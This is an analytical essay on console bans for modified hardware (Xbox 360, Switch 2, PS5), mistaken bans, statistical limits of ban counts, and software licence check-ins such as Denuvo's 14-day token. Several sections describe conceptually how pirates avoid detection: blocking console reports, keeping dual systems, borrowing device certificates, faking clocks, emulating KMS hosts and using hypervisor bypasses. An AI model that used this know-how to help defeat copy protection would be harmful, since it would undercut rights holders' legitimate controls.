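Delaying bans makes it harder for owners to work out how their consoles were detected. If an owner changes one thing on a modified console every day for 60 days and the maker bans it on the evening of day 20, the owner will suspect that day's change. If the ban comes on day 60 instead, any of the 60 changes could be responsible. Owners can still narrow these down by comparing notes, since a wave hits thousands of them at once and they can look for what their consoles had in common. After the 2008 wave, TechRadar's *Microsoft bans modified Xbox users from playing* reported that nobody had really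 worked out how Microsoft told modified consoles from legitimate ones. Some players said Microsoft had banned them even though they had run copied games only with the network cable unplugged. The console may have kept a record of those games, or Microsoft may have found the altered disc drive when they reconnected.

Delay also lets a console maker catch more people. Suppose 1,000 owners a month adopt a new modification, and all the others would go offline once they heard about the first bans. A maker that starts banning after a week catches a few hundred people. If it waits six months, it can ban 6,000 in a day. But by then those owners have played copied games online without penalty for three months on average, and some have sold their consoles to buyers who don't know about the modification. Long gaps between waves probably weaken deterrence too, as Raz's surprise suggests.

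The timing of the bans is the hardest evidence to interpret, because a cluster around a game launch fits several explanations. Takahashi inferred that Microsoft was preparing for the surge of players that *Modern Warfare 2* would bring. HEXUS had linked the 2008 bans to three big games that had appeared on file-sharing sites, and noted that the bans came just before Microsoft introduced a new version of the console's interface. AbingtonIP saw a plan to increase revenue. But a big release would produce more bans even if nobody had planned the timing, because more modified consoles connect that week and because playing a game before its release date is a sign of piracy.

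Companies themselves have said much less. Whitten called the contest with pirates "a cat and mouse game". Toulouse, the enforcement head who admitted the mistaken disc-drive bans, gave the fullest statement in September 2011, in Engadget's *Microsoft reversing recent Xbox Live bans caused by software error* (2011). Toulouse refused to say what a faulty check had been looking for, saying that "entire internet forums" studied every word Microsoft said about detection to get round it. Toulouse was explaining why Microsoft keeps its methods secret and did not mention delaying bans, though the same worry would be a good reason to delay them.

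Toulouse, in *A Guest Post from Stepto Regarding Console Suspensions*, also wrote that for most bans the team reviewed a lot of data and examined the console's behaviour before acting. Human review may therefore account for some of the delay. No console maker appears to have published a comparison of delayed and prompt bans, so the three explanations remain reasonable guesses about motive.

### The Switch 2 bans of June 2025

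Nintendo acted much faster when people began to use the MIG flash cartridge on the Switch 2. An update from the cartridge's makers had allowed it to run copies of original Switch games on the new console. Reports of bans appeared on 16 June 2025, less than two weeks after the console went on sale, and Tom's Hardware covered them in *After just 12 days, Nintendo is already nuking Switch 2 console accounts*.

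Nintendo banned consoles but not their owners' Nintendo accounts. A banned console lost access to online play, Nintendo's shop, YouTube and cloud storage for saved games. Nintendo did not publish the number of consoles it banned.

Because the bans came within days, owners could easily guess the cause. BGR's *Nintendo Switch 2 Bans* told readers that using the cartridge would trigger an immediate ban. Nintendo gained a public warning before most future owners had bought the console, but gave up any secrecy that a delay would have preserved. Owners still didn't know which property of the cartridge Nintendo could detect.

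One of the owners who said they had run only copies of their own games called those copies "perfectly legal". Whether such a ban is a false positive depends on the rule being enforced. If the rule is against playing games one has not paid for, these owners may have been innocent. If it is against using unauthorised hardware, Nintendo made no mistake, because the cartridge is not an authorised accessory. A count of bans would include both these owners and those who played games they had not paid for.

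Morris (2025) reports in *Pirating games on your Nintendo Switch?* that Nintendo also introduced a stronger penalty than a ban. In May 2025 it changed its user agreement so that it could make a device "permanently unusable in whole or in part" if the owner circumvented its protections. Morris noted that Nintendo had not said how it would do this, but that its regular system updates could carry the necessary code. A console that never connects would not receive such an update, so this penalty, like a ban, would not affect it.

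The banned consoles still played games in June 2025, although press reports often said that Nintendo had "bricked" them, or made them useless. Procon-SP, the consumer protection agency of the Brazilian state of São Paulo, objected to the clause that would let Nintendo do this. According to BGR, the agency considered the practice abusive but had not sued.

### The mistaken bans of September 2026

From 5 September 2026, Switch 2 owners in Asia, Europe and the United States reported the error code for a permanent ban. Notebookcheck relayed one Chinese player's estimate that at least 150 people had posted about it on RedNote, a Chinese social network. It also described two cases. An owner in Indonesia had bought the console new in June, with a serial number that matched the box, and had used only new games. The only unusual detail was a code for a year's online subscription, which came from the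 same retailer and might have been fraudulently obtained. An owner in Japan had bought the console and games from Yodobashi Camera, a large retail chain, and saw the error two days later.

Another reason to believe the banned owners was that nobody was publicly known to have broken the Switch 2's own locks, as Parreno (2026) pointed out in *Did Nintendo Ban Your Switch 2 This Weekend?* Flash cartridges were the main way to run copied games on the console, and many of the banned owners turned out not to have used one.

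Nintendo began lifting the bans within about two days. GamesRadar+'s *Sudden wave of Switch 2 online bans* traced the explanation to a player who had phoned customer service twice. On the second call, the agent acknowledged a server problem and said a fix was coming. The ban was gone after the player restarted the console, and other owners reported the same. Nintendo made no public statement at the time, so we don't know how many consoles it banned by mistake or what went wrong on the server.

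A support agent had told the Japanese owner that illegal software was to blame for the ban. The agent was probably reading the reason attached to the ban, and had no independent knowledge of the console. Customers and journalists tend to treat a statement like that as confirmation that the ban was correct, but in this case the agent seems to have repeated the error.

Microsoft had made a similar mistake in 2011. A software fault caused the wrongly marked disc drives mentioned earlier and affected bans between 29 August and 9 September of that year. Toulouse said that rarely used enforcement software on the console itself had flagged machines that nobody had tampered with. Microsoft stopped using the software and gave each affected owner three months of Xbox Live and points worth $20. Toulouse said the company knew exactly which consoles were affected, but gave no number beyond "a very small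 percentage" of users. Microsoft had used almost the same phrase for the consoles it banned in 2008 and 2009.

Both faults produced many bans in a few days, which probably helped the owners. One owner who truthfully denies modifying a console is hard to tell from a pirate who is lying, but hundreds of denials in the same week give the maker a reason to check its own system. An error that hit one console a month would be much harder to notice.

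### Second-hand buyers

Like a ban on a cartridge certificate, a console ban can fall on someone who buys the item later.

Tom's Hardware reports that the owner banned in 2025 after buying four used cartridges reached a human at Nintendo support at once and found the process painless. Other users warned that it does not always go so well. It was unclear whether the buyer could safely put those cartridges back in the console. If the previous owner was still playing copies, the same duplicate could appear again.

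BGR described a buyer whose second-hand Switch 2 arrived already banned, and warned that Walmart and other shops might be unknowingly selling such consoles. It advised buyers to check for the error code before paying. A banned console still runs cartridges that contain a whole game, but its new owner can't download anything. This rules out games sold on Game-Key Cards, which hold only permission to download a game.

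The person who broke the rule may get most of the money back by selling the console to someone who doesn't ask whether it is banned. The ban then punishes the buyer, but the maker still records it as having excluded a modified console.

### What a banned owner can do

In 2009, banned Xbox 360s displayed a message saying there was "no recourse". EFF examined the terms of service and found that they gave Microsoft "complete and sole discretion" over how it ran Xbox Live. They also let Microsoft send data to a console to check for modifications, but gave the owner no right to see the results.

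Toulouse promised in 2011 to revisit the appeals process and make it more transparent. Caoili (2011) reported that Microsoft changed its terms that December to require owners in the United States to take disputes to binding arbitration instead of court. Mirando (2012) describes a class action that Ann Talyancich nevertheless filed in federal court in Seattle on behalf of everyone in the United States whose console Microsoft had banned. Talyancich had about 12 months left on a subscription and some unspent points, and could not get a refund for either.

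Nintendo has been inconsistent about whether permanent bans can be reversed. In June 2025, support agents told the owner of a banned Switch 2 that Nintendo could not revoke permanent bans, according to GamesRadar+. Nintendo then said it had banned that console by accident and began reversing the ban. The bans of September 2026 were also labelled permanent but lasted about two days.

An owner usually gets an error code and a general statement that someone has broken the user agreement. The notice does not name the game or the date, or describe the test that the console failed. Without these details, even an innocent owner has difficulty challenging a ban. Nintendo has accepted receipts and photographs as evidence that an owner bought a cartridge in good faith, but a photograph cannot show that a console's software or disc drive is unmodified. Toulouse refused to explain what the maker had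 detected because pirates would also read the explanation and could use it to avoid detection.

### What a count of bans can establish

The ban waves show that a maker can identify large numbers of modified devices when they reconnect and refuse them service. Microsoft did this repeatedly over several years with the Xbox 360, and even the lowest estimate for 2009 is a large number of consoles.

The ban waves provide much less evidence about accuracy. Suppose a maker checks 20 million consoles, of which 400,000 are modified. Its test catches 90% of these and wrongly flags one unmodified console in every 1,000. It would then ban 360,000 modified consoles and 19,600 unmodified ones, so about one banned owner in 19 would be innocent. The maker could truthfully announce that it had banned "a small percentage" of its members whether or not the test made mistakes. To find out, outsiders would need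 an independent inspection of a sample of banned consoles, which no maker has published. The bans that makers reversed give only a minimum for the number of errors, and banned owners' protests are not reliable evidence because guilty owners protest too.

The effect on piracy is also uncertain. The number of bans can rise because more people are pirating games or because detection has improved, and the count alone can't distinguish the two. Nor does it record what owners did next. Raz told the BBC, "I wouldn't do it again", and was thinking of switching to a PlayStation 3. The seller AFP quoted wanted to exchange a banned Xbox for an unbanned one, and did not mind if the replacement was modified. The blogger who seems to have started the rumour of a million bans advised readers who downloaded their games to stay off Xbox Live until after Christmas and then carry on playing online.

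## How pirates stayed offline and what the ban counts miss

Many owners of modified consoles keep them offline permanently, rather than just until after Christmas as that blogger advised. Others want some of the maker's online services and try to connect without revealing the modification. These methods differ in what owners give up and in which of the maker's detection signals they remove.

### Ways of staying out of sight

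Never connecting removes all four types of signal. Owners give up more by staying offline on newer consoles, which depend more on servers. Frank (2026) writes in *PS5-Jailbreak oder PSN?* that the owner of an offline PlayStation 5 loses normal use of Sony's shop, some use of saved games in the cloud, and the checking of digital licences. Without those checks, owners may have trouble opening games they have already bought. SecurityDog adds that some games may not start at all. Owners also lose more over time, because new games often need newer system software.

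"Offline" here usually means disconnected from the console maker's network, though the console may still be on the internet. Multiplayer.it's *Il jailbreak di PS5 si diffonde, Sony corre ai ripari* describes Overdrive, an imitation of Sony's shop that let owners of modified PlayStation 5s download games directly in October 2026. A console could download copied games this way for hours without contacting Sony.

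Some owners connect to the maker's network but block the console's reports. The maker then receives no error reports or play records, but the console still identifies itself whenever it uses the maker's services. The owner can still use some online functions but has to keep the blocking up to date, because a single report that gets through may contain months of records. A console that plays online every day and never sends a report may look odd, but honest owners can turn off some reports too.

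An owner can also keep two systems on one console, a clean one for going online and a modified one for playing copied games offline. When the console connects, it runs the maker's own software, so a measurement of its current state finds nothing wrong. Keeping two systems takes up storage space and is somewhat inconvenient. It also requires discipline, because both systems share the same hardware and device certificate, and a single mistake exposes the console under its real identity. A trace of a copied game may also pass from one system to the other. AliceTheAlice, the Switch owner banned in June 2020, suspected a trace of this kind.

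A second console separates copied games from online play more completely. The modified console never goes online and the other is unmodified, so the maker sees an ordinary customer who perhaps buys fewer games than most. The user does have to buy another console. Someone whose console is already banned can keep it for copied games and buy another for online play, which gives the maker an extra sale.

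The riskiest response is to use another console's identity. The modified console presents a device certificate from a console that the maker has not banned, which hides its own record. The owner needs someone to supply the certificate, and using it is a further deception that may carry its own legal risks. As with a copied cartridge, the duplicate can reveal the scheme, and a ban on the certificate would also shut out the original console.

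### The PlayStation 5 in autumn 2026

The PlayStation 5 is a recent example of how owners choose between modifying a console and using its network. Around the end of 2025, hackers found keys belonging to the console's first start-up code, which Sony cannot change on consoles it has already sold. The keys decrypt the next stage of the start-up software, so people can read it and look for flaws. In *Sony Faces Unpatchable PS5 Jailbreak Threat After ROM Keys Leak*, Harper predicted permanently modified consoles and expected Sony to ban them from its network. But the following autumn's jailbreaks, modifications that exploit such flaws, relied on later software that Sony could still repair.

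A jailbreak called Relapse became public in late September 2026. According to Frank, it combined flaws in the console's web browser and kernel, and it worked on system versions 7.00 to 13.60. *PS5 Jailbreaks Are Escalating at an Unprecedented Pace* (Barker, 2026) pointed out on 6 October that most consoles without the latest software were vulnerable, because Sony had released 13.60 only in July. In mid-October developers added Byepervisor Reborn, which attacked the hypervisor, a software layer that guards the operating system. Its documentation listed 13.20 and 13.60 as fully supported.

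SecurityDog and Multiplayer.it wrote that the jailbreaks worked on versions up to and including 14.00, but Frank wrote that they did not work on 14.00. Frank's account matches the developers' documentation and is probably more accurate for mid-October. If so, a console on 14.00 could not have been running either jailbreak, which matters for judging what Sony did next.

Updating fixes the flaws, so consoles that nobody had updated became valuable. Barker described hobbyists rushing to buy them and thought this might partly explain why the retailer GameStop was charging up to $1,500 for a used PlayStation 5 Pro. According to Lenta.ru's *Sony начала блокировать консоли PlayStation 5* (2026), the Pro cost 80,000 roubles in Russia in spring and 150,000 by early autumn. Relapse had only just appeared by then, so most of that increase probably had other causes.

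Reports of bans began about a week after the jailbreak. On 7 October, Tamindir's *Jailbreak Yapılan PS5'lere Yasak Riski* covered a social media screenshot of a banned console and noted that Sony's licence agreement gives the company wide powers. The next day, PlayGround.ru's *Сообщается о блокировке взломанных консолей PS5 и связанных с ними учётных записей* reported that modified consoles and their linked accounts were being banned when they connected. Matteo (2026), in *Les joueurs sur PS5 jailbreakée risquent gros*, attributed the worry about bans to one person's testimony.

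Lenta.ru described one case in which an owner had bought a new console about three months earlier, installed a jailbreak and then lost access to Sony's online services. The console could still play games from discs. A screenshot showed an error code that, according to Sony's documentation, means Sony has restricted its services, possibly for a breach of the terms of use. The story came from an X account about *Grand Theft Auto VI* and reached Lenta.ru through the Brazilian site Hardware.com.br, whose journalists found no sign of mass bans. Sony had not commented. Lenta.ru's headline still said that Sony had begun blocking consoles.

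The reports in several languages may all go back to this one owner. If the screenshot is genuine, it shows that Sony restricted one console, but not that Sony detected the jailbreak, because the owner could have broken the terms in another way. PlayGround.ru's *Sony не оставляет без внимания пользователей PS5* relayed further reports of bans on 23 October. These make it more likely that Sony was banning modified consoles, but they are not enough to estimate how many.

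There is better evidence that consoles need a minimum software version to use network functions. On 14 October, a Reddit user posted a picture of a console on version 14.00 displaying a message that it needed an update before it could use them. It needed version 14.10, which Sony had released at the beginning of the month. The message came from the console's own software, so anyone with a similar console could check it without waiting for Sony to confirm it, whereas a ban notice on one console is much harder for others to reproduce.

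### Did *Grand Theft Auto VI* need version 14.10?

Sony had a second way to press owners to update. *Grand Theft Auto VI*, the year's most anticipated game, was due on 19 November, and in October dataminers claimed that it would need version 14.10. If they were right, owners would have to give up the jailbreak to play it.

The claimed version number soon changed. Sony released version 14.22 on 2 November, and its release note listed only security fixes. Parreno (2026), in *GTA 6 Now Has To Be Played On PS5's Latest System Update*, reported that PlayStation Game Size, the account behind the original claim, was hinting at 14.22. Neither Sony nor the game's publisher, Take-Two, had confirmed either number.

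PlayStation Support confirmed on 18 November, the day before the release, that Sony had issued an update "required before playing Grand Theft Auto VI". *GTA 6 Requires New PS5 Firmware Update to Play* (Barker, 2026) identified it as 14.23, which had come out a day earlier. So 14.10 was not enough, although the claim may have been accurate for the October version of the game. Barker called the move unprecedented because Sony usually lets people keep playing for a while before it makes an update mandatory.

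GamesRadar+'s *Sony issues mandatory PS5 update to play GTA 6* reported that many people assumed Sony was trying to stop piracy, though Sony did not say so. The timing supports that assumption, because a well-known member of the modding community had recently reported extracting a game's program file on 14.22, without naming the game. GamesRadar+ also wrote that consoles could not use network features until their owners installed 14.23. If so, the minimum required version had risen from 14.10 to 14.23 in about five weeks.

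The pressure seemed to work for a time. In October, Campbell (2026) had reported a video of an apparent attack on what was then the newest firmware, in *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked*. But on 13 November Echo Stretch, who makes videos about modifying PlayStation consoles, warned followers that prospects for copying games on the 14 series looked poor. Parreno (2026), in *Hacker Confirms GTA 6 Won't Be Dumped On PS5's Latest Firmware*, quoted Echo Stretch's advice about GTA 6: "just buy it and enjoy it."

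According to PlayGround.ru's *GTA 6 запустили на старых прошивках PS5 благодаря бэкпорту*, videos said to show GTA 6 running on a modified PS5 with firmware 11.60 appeared six days after the game's release. Matteo (2026), in *GTA 6 tournerait déjà sur des PS5 jailbreakées malgré les restrictions*, wrote that modders had reportedly got it running without the mandatory update. Spider's Web's *GTA 6 na PS5 bez kupowania gry. Mit bezpieczeństwa konsol właśnie upadł* (2026) was more definite, reporting that somebody had extracted and unlocked the game's files, but it admitted that it was unclear how a game that required 14.23 could run on such old firmware.

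PlayGround.ru attributed it to a backport, meaning that someone had adapted the game to run on older system software. This is plausible because the console itself enforces a game's version requirement, so the owner of a modified console may be able to remove it. Sony's servers enforce the minimum version for the network, and the owner cannot modify those. The owner would have to make the console appear to the server to be running newer software, and Nintendo made this harder on the Switch by requiring a secret key that came with each version. The November reports are about running the game and do not show that a console on 11.60 could get back onto Sony's network.

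### A choice that identifies nobody

A version floor makes the owner of a modified console choose between installing the update, which removes the jailbreak, and keeping the jailbreak without network access. GAMINGbible's *PS5 owners will lose access to PSN* (2026) described the choice as conforming or losing online functions. Sony benefits either way, but an owner who updates looks like any other customer who updated that week, and one who refuses looks like someone who has stopped playing.

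Sony could learn a little from which consoles fail to come back online. Suppose 10 million consoles are below a new minimum software version and 100,000 of them are modified. If 98% of the owners of unmodified consoles update within two months and no owners of modified ones do, 198,000 unmodified and 100,000 modified consoles remain. The modified share rises from one in 100 to about one in three. That would help with an estimate, but it would be a poor basis for punishment because about two-thirds of the remaining consoles are unmodified.

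A minimum software version can even make detection harder, because a server that rejects a console for running an old version never checks the game the owner wanted to play. On the Switch, for instance, the console must update before the cartridge or download is checked. The server may record which console tried to connect, but running an old version does not itself break the rules.

The burden of system updates falls mostly on honest owners, because they are the great majority. Between the start of October and 17 November, Sony released system software versions 14.10, 14.20, 14.22 and 14.23. In *PS5's War Against Jailbreaks Triggers Fresh Wave of Criticism*, Barker (2026) quoted a Polish player who was angry that even disc games would not run without the latest version. Barker replied that consoles had worked this way since the PlayStation 3, and blamed the pirates.

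Barker also pointed out that many discs contain the update they need, and that owners can download updates from Sony's website without connecting the console to the internet. So a maker can deliver a repair to a console that never goes online, but won't find out whether the owner installed it.

### What a number of bans implies

Staying offline also changes what a ban count can say about the number of modified consoles. Let *N* be the number of modified consoles, *r* the share of them that reconnect while the maker is checking, and *s* the share of those that the maker detects and bans. Let *M* be the number of unmodified consoles that connect, and *f* the false-positive rate, meaning the share of these that the maker bans by mistake. The number of bans is then

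*B* = *N* · *r* · *s* + *M* · *f*

The maker knows *B* and can find out roughly how many consoles connect, but outsiders often know neither. Nobody can observe *N* or *r* directly, because the consoles needed to measure them stay offline.

As an illustration, we can set *B* = 600,000, the number that circulated in 2009, and assume no false positives. If 90% of all modified consoles connect and the maker catches 90% of those, *N* is about 740,000. If only 30% connect, the same number of bans implies about 2.2 million. The table adds other values, including a catch rate of 50%.

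| Share of modified consoles that reconnect | Modified consoles if the maker catches 90% | Modified consoles if the maker catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.74 million | 1.33 million |
| 60% | 1.11 million | 2.00 million |
| 30% | 2.22 million | 4.00 million |
| 10% | 6.67 million | 12.00 million |

The number of bans depends on *r* and *s* only through their product, so a maker that sees few bans can't tell from that number alone whether most pirates stay offline or connect without being detected. Of the responses described earlier, never connecting lowers *r*. Blocking reports, keeping a clean system and borrowing an identity lower *s*, because the console connects but the maker is less likely to recognise it. Buying a second console lowers *r* and also adds an unmodified machine to *M*.

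False positives hardly affect the estimate of *N* in this example. With 20 million unmodified consoles and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the maker bans 20,000 people by mistake. Subtracting these from the 600,000 lowers each estimate of *N* by about 3%, whereas the uncertainty about *r* changes it severalfold.

Mistaken bans matter much more once pirates learn to stay offline. Suppose there are 1 million modified consoles and the other numbers stay the same. If 90% of them connect, the maker bans 810,000 modified consoles and 20,000 innocent ones, so about 2% of the bans are mistakes. If 10% connect, the share of mistakes is 18%. If only 1% connect, the maker bans 9,000 modified consoles and the same 20,000 innocent ones, so more than two-thirds of the bans are mistakes. The share rises even though the test is as accurate as before, because fewer of the consoles it checks are modified.

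The number of bans can change from year to year even when the number of modified consoles does not. If there are 1 million unbanned modified consoles in each of two years and the maker bans 90% of those that connect, a fall in the share connecting from 80% to 40% after the first wave would cut bans from 720,000 to 360,000. The maker could then wrongly report that violations had halved.

### Counting modified consoles another way

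An independent estimate of *N* would settle much of this. Sales of modification devices look like a promising source, because sellers have to make and ship something for each customer. The best-known court case is *United States v. Bowser*, against Gary Bowser, who spoke publicly for Team Xecuter, a group that sold devices and software for running copied games on the Switch and other consoles. He pleaded guilty in 2021, and a federal court in Seattle sentenced him to 40 months in prison in 2022.

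The best-known figures in the case are in dollars. The US Department of Justice put game companies' losses at more than $65 million, and Bowser's plea agreement described the group's proceeds as at least tens of millions of dollars. Converting either figure into a number of consoles requires further assumptions. If each lost sale was a $60 game, $65 million is about 1.1 million games, which could mean 1.1 million consoles whose owners each bought one game fewer, or about 220,000 whose owners each bought five fewer. If the group's average sale was $40, proceeds of $20 million would mean 500,000 sales, and proceeds of $80 million would mean 2 million.

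Even an exact sales figure would not equal the number of modified Switches. Team Xecuter sold products for several consoles, some customers probably bought more than one, and some stock may never have reached a user. Sales would also miss any owners of early Switches who used free software instead. The proceeds are good evidence of a large market, with perhaps hundreds of thousands of customers, but an estimate of *N* based on them could be several times too high or too low. The figure for the proceeds also comes from a prosecution, where the two sides negotiate over the size of the loss, which affects the sentence.

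Counts of homebrew downloads are easier to get. Homebrew is software that hobbyists write for a console without its maker's approval, and sites that host it often publish how many times each file has been downloaded. If a tool has had 20 releases and 1 million total downloads, it could have 50,000 users who each downloaded every release or 1 million who each downloaded it once. Some people also download the tool but never install it, while others get it from sites that the count doesn't cover. Download counts are better for showing change, because a sudden increase after a new jailbreak probably means that more people are trying it. They cannot show how many of those people run copied games.

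Researchers could in principle count consoles that never connect by surveying owners, but modification is rare. If 2% of owners have modified their consoles, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 of them. Even if all 20 admit it, the true share could easily be from 1.2% to 3.1%, which for 20 million owners means roughly 250,000 to 610,000 consoles. Owners who have modified their consoles also have a reason to deny it, which lowers the estimate. But if 1% of the owners of unmodified consoles misread the question and answer yes, the estimate rises by about half. A poll on a forum for modders avoids the problem of rarity but cannot measure what share of all owners they are.

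Researchers can protect people who answer embarrassing questions by having each person toss a coin in private, answer yes if it lands heads, and otherwise tell the truth. Nobody can tell why a particular person answered yes, but researchers can estimate the true share by subtracting one half from the share of yes answers and doubling the result. The coin adds a lot of noise, so with 1,000 people the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, three times the 2% being measured.

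A cheaper approach would be to find modified consoles without using the network and check how many the maker has banned. If repair shops examined 1,000 modified consoles and found 270 banned, that 27% share would be a direct estimate of *r* times *s*. If the maker had announced 600,000 correct bans, *N* would then be about 2.2 million. Sampling error alone would give a range of about 2.0 to 2.5 million, far narrower than any range the court figures allow.

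The estimate of *N* would depend on where the consoles came from. Classified advertisements would include too many banned consoles, making the estimate too low, because owners sell consoles that can no longer go online, as they did on Craigslist in 2009. Repair shops are probably better, but an owner who modifies consoles at home may never visit one. The method also needs an accurate total from the console maker, and makers have generally refused to publish one.

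Prices are further evidence, although they reflect demand rather than how many people modify their consoles. If a console with old firmware sells for more than an updated one of the same model, at least some buyers value being able to modify it more than access to the network. But the premium also depends on supply, so a few thousand eager hobbyists could drive it up if few old consoles are for sale.

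### Did the bans reduce piracy or hide it?

One view is that the bans only hid piracy, because the owners who mattered most to the maker learned to stay offline, kept playing copied games and stopped appearing in its records. The 2026 jailbreaks partly support this view, since people paid extra for consoles that could never safely go online, and Overdrive shows that people wanted copied games on them. SecurityDog reported that when Overdrive disappeared, possibly after a legal threat from Sony, clones soon replaced it.

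The opposing view is that being forced offline is the penalty. A console without online play, a shop or new games is worth much less to most people, so a maker that confines piracy to these consoles has achieved most of what it wanted. Echo Stretch, who knew more about modifying consoles than almost anyone asking for advice, recommended buying the game. Take-Two's chief executive, Strauss Zelnick, said the business had been "largely immune to piracy concerns", though he has an interest in reassuring investors.

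Both can be true at once, because owners differ in how much they value the network. Imagine 100 people who would run copied games if there were no penalty. Sixty of them value online play more than the free games, and the other 40 value it less. Without bans, all 100 modify their consoles and connect. Once the maker starts banning, the 60 stop running copied games and the 40 keep running them offline. Violations on the network fall from 100 to zero, while piracy falls by 60%. The maker would also see zero violations if all 100 had stopped, or if all 100 had carried on offline.

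The 40 who still pirate offline are the hardest for the maker to detect and would be least affected by another ban. The maker can't treat the empty record as proof of success, nor can a critic assume that everyone who disappeared is still pirating, since 60 of them stopped. Telling the two groups apart would require measuring offline piracy before and after a ban wave, for example by following the same group of owners. We don't know of a study that has done this.

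Even a short delay may be valuable for a big release. An owner who updated on 18 November to play *Grand Theft Auto VI* at launch had to buy the game and lost the jailbreak. If the reports from 26 November are right, an owner who refused to update had to wait only about a week before a copy ran on an old console. The number of people who made each choice is unknown, and Sony would see only those who updated and connected.

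## Software licences that stop working without a check-in

A PlayStation 5 owner who refuses Sony's updates loses access to the PlayStation Network, but the console still runs the games already on it. Makers of PC games and business software have tried to keep control over customers who stay offline by limiting how long a program can run without checking in. Depending on the licence, the program must check in once, at intervals or continuously.

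### One-time activation

Under one-time activation, a program contacts its maker's server when the user first starts it. It sends proof of purchase and details of the computer, such as the type of processor and the version of the operating system. The server checks the purchase and returns a licence token that contains those details and the maker's signature. Each time the program starts again, it verifies the signature and compares the computer's current details with those in the stored token. These checks need no network, so the program can run offline for years.

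Denuvo, the best-known protection for PC games, has mostly worked this way. An Austrian company of the same name, owned by the security firm Irdeto, sells it to game publishers. Notebookcheck's *Denuvo bolsters DRM in Steam games, even as hypervisor achieves piracy milestone* says that a game may need a new token after a change to the computer, and that too many changes can lock the buyer out for 24 hours. This happened to people playing *Pragmata* on Linux through Proton, software that runs Windows games on Linux, because new versions of Proton counted towards a limit of five machines.

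Activation gives the maker one dated record linking an account to a computer, and the maker usually receives nothing more until the computer changes. As with a download ticket on the Switch, copying the token to another machine is not enough to pirate the software. The pirate must also make the second computer report the same identifying details as the first, or alter the program so that it runs even when those details don't match.

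A check-in does not require an internet connection. For years Microsoft let people activate Windows by telephone. The user read out a number from the screen and typed in the number that Microsoft gave in return. A licence check can therefore work on a computer that never goes online, provided someone is willing to relay the numbers.

### Tokens that expire

A licence token can also include an expiry date. The server signs the date along with the rest of the token, so changing it invalidates the signature. The program checks the date against the computer's clock, and once it has passed, the program either won't run or runs with fewer functions. To continue, the program must get a token with a later date, which the server can withhold, for example if the buyer has since had a refund.

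The maker now receives a series of dated records for each licensed copy, and staying offline works only until the token expires. But a pirate can keep an old token valid by making the computer's clock always report a date before the expiry date. Imitating the server is harder, because an imitation lacks the private key needed to sign new tokens.

Windows activation expires on many of the computers that companies and universities own. The organisation runs its own activation server, called a Key Management Service (KMS) host. According to Microsoft's documentation, an activation lasts 180 days, and each computer tries to renew it every seven days. A successful renewal restarts the 180 days. The host activates with Microsoft once and need not contact the company again, so Microsoft does not see the renewals. A computer that does not renew in time keeps running, but Windows displays reminders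 and locks some settings.

Imitations of the KMS host have circulated for many years. The computer and the host authenticate each other using secret keys that both hold, so anyone who extracts the keys from a copy of Windows can produce a reply that the computer will accept. Public-key signatures, like those on consoles, avoid this weakness.

### Permanent connections

The strictest design requires a connection for as long as the program runs, and the program stops immediately or within minutes if the connection drops. The maker gets a record of every session and its length, and can notice when someone uses one account in two places at once. Because the program has no stored token to copy or expiry date to evade, pirates have to remove its dependence on the server or replace the server with their own.

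Software is harder to run without its server when the server does more of the work. *SimCity*, a city-building game that Electronic Arts released in March 2013, needed a constant connection, and its developers said their servers carried out part of the simulation. Within days, a player had altered the game so that it kept running offline, but could not save a city because saved games were on the company's servers. Electronic Arts added an official offline mode a year later. A game whose servers run a whole shared world is much harder to run without them.

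### Denuvo and the 14-day token

Denuvo's activation failed on a large scale in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected* traces this to a method that two piracy groups, MKDev and DenuvOwO, developed in late 2025. The method, a hypervisor bypass, adds a layer of software beneath Windows. HotHardware explains that this layer intercepts Denuvo's requests for information about the computer and returns false answers, so Denuvo keeps running but detects nothing wrong.

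An anonymous cracker known as voices38 changes the game itself. Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*, describes voices38's releases as old-fashioned cracks that patch Denuvo's checks directly, and says people like them because they do not require turning off Windows security features. Tom's Hardware wrote that voices38 had fully stripped Denuvo from a few games, but DSOGaming said that Denuvo still runs in the background of every cracked game. Whether Denuvo still runs may affect a game's speed, but the publisher loses control of the copy either way.

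A Reddit thread tracking Denuvo games reported on 26 April 2026 that all of them had been cracked or bypassed, according to GamingOnLinux (2026). The claim excluded virtual-reality games and, as Techdirt's *With Denuvo Completely Defeated, 2K Turns To Annoying Online Check In Requirement* noted, games that need a server to work at all. Chee (2026), in *Denuvo, 2K Games Add 14-Day Online Check-Ins To Counter Piracy*, observed that far more games appeared to have been bypassed than cracked.

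At the end of March, Irdeto promised a response, saying it was working on updated versions for the affected games, according to PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow*. In the last week of April, news sites reported that *NBA 2K25*, *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns*, all published by Take-Two's subsidiary 2K, needed a new token every 14 days. VGC's *As hackers say they've cracked Denuvo DRM* explained that after 14 days a game would not load until the player went online and obtained a new token.

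Many sites carried this news, but much of it came from Andreh, a developer of the bypass, and Pirat_Nation, an X account that passed on Andreh's findings. The number of articles is therefore little extra evidence that the report is correct. Neither 2K nor Irdeto seems to have announced the change. The report is still probably correct, because Andreh had examined the games closely.

Tom's Hardware wrote that the bypass could not imitate the new check, because the check involved a request to Denuvo's servers and a reply. Suppose a player's token expires on 14 May. The bypass can supply any answer the game needs about the computer, but a new token must contain a later date signed with a private key that only Denuvo's server has. Replaying a reply recorded in April would not help, because its signed date would be too old.

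Tom's Hardware added that someone could still remove the code that does the check. The game, like a modified console, would then no longer act on the signature. The code that stops or continues a program after a check runs on the player's own computer, so a cracker who finds that code can change it. Denuvo disguises its code to make such places hard to find, which is why a crack takes more work than a bypass.

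### Did the 14-day check hold?

Within days, a Reddit user who claimed to represent DenuvOwO called the account of an unbeatable check "far from the truth", Chee reported on 29 April. The user said the group had updated its bypass for the three games, and for *TopSpin 2K25*, to give them a date on which the old token was still valid. If this is right, the bypass did not need a new token, although Tom's Hardware was correct that it could not produce one.

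The user's connection to the group is unconfirmed, and we don't know of an independent test. The claim is plausible, though, because the bypass already controlled the information the game received about the computer, and the date is more information of that kind. In July, PlayGround.ru's *DenuvOwO выпустили обновления гипервизор-взломов для Monster Hunter Stories 3 и NBA 2K26* also reported that DenuvOwO had updated its bypass for *NBA 2K26*, one of these games. The group would have little reason to maintain a bypass that stopped working after a fortnight. Pirates had therefore probably defeated the check by the end of April.

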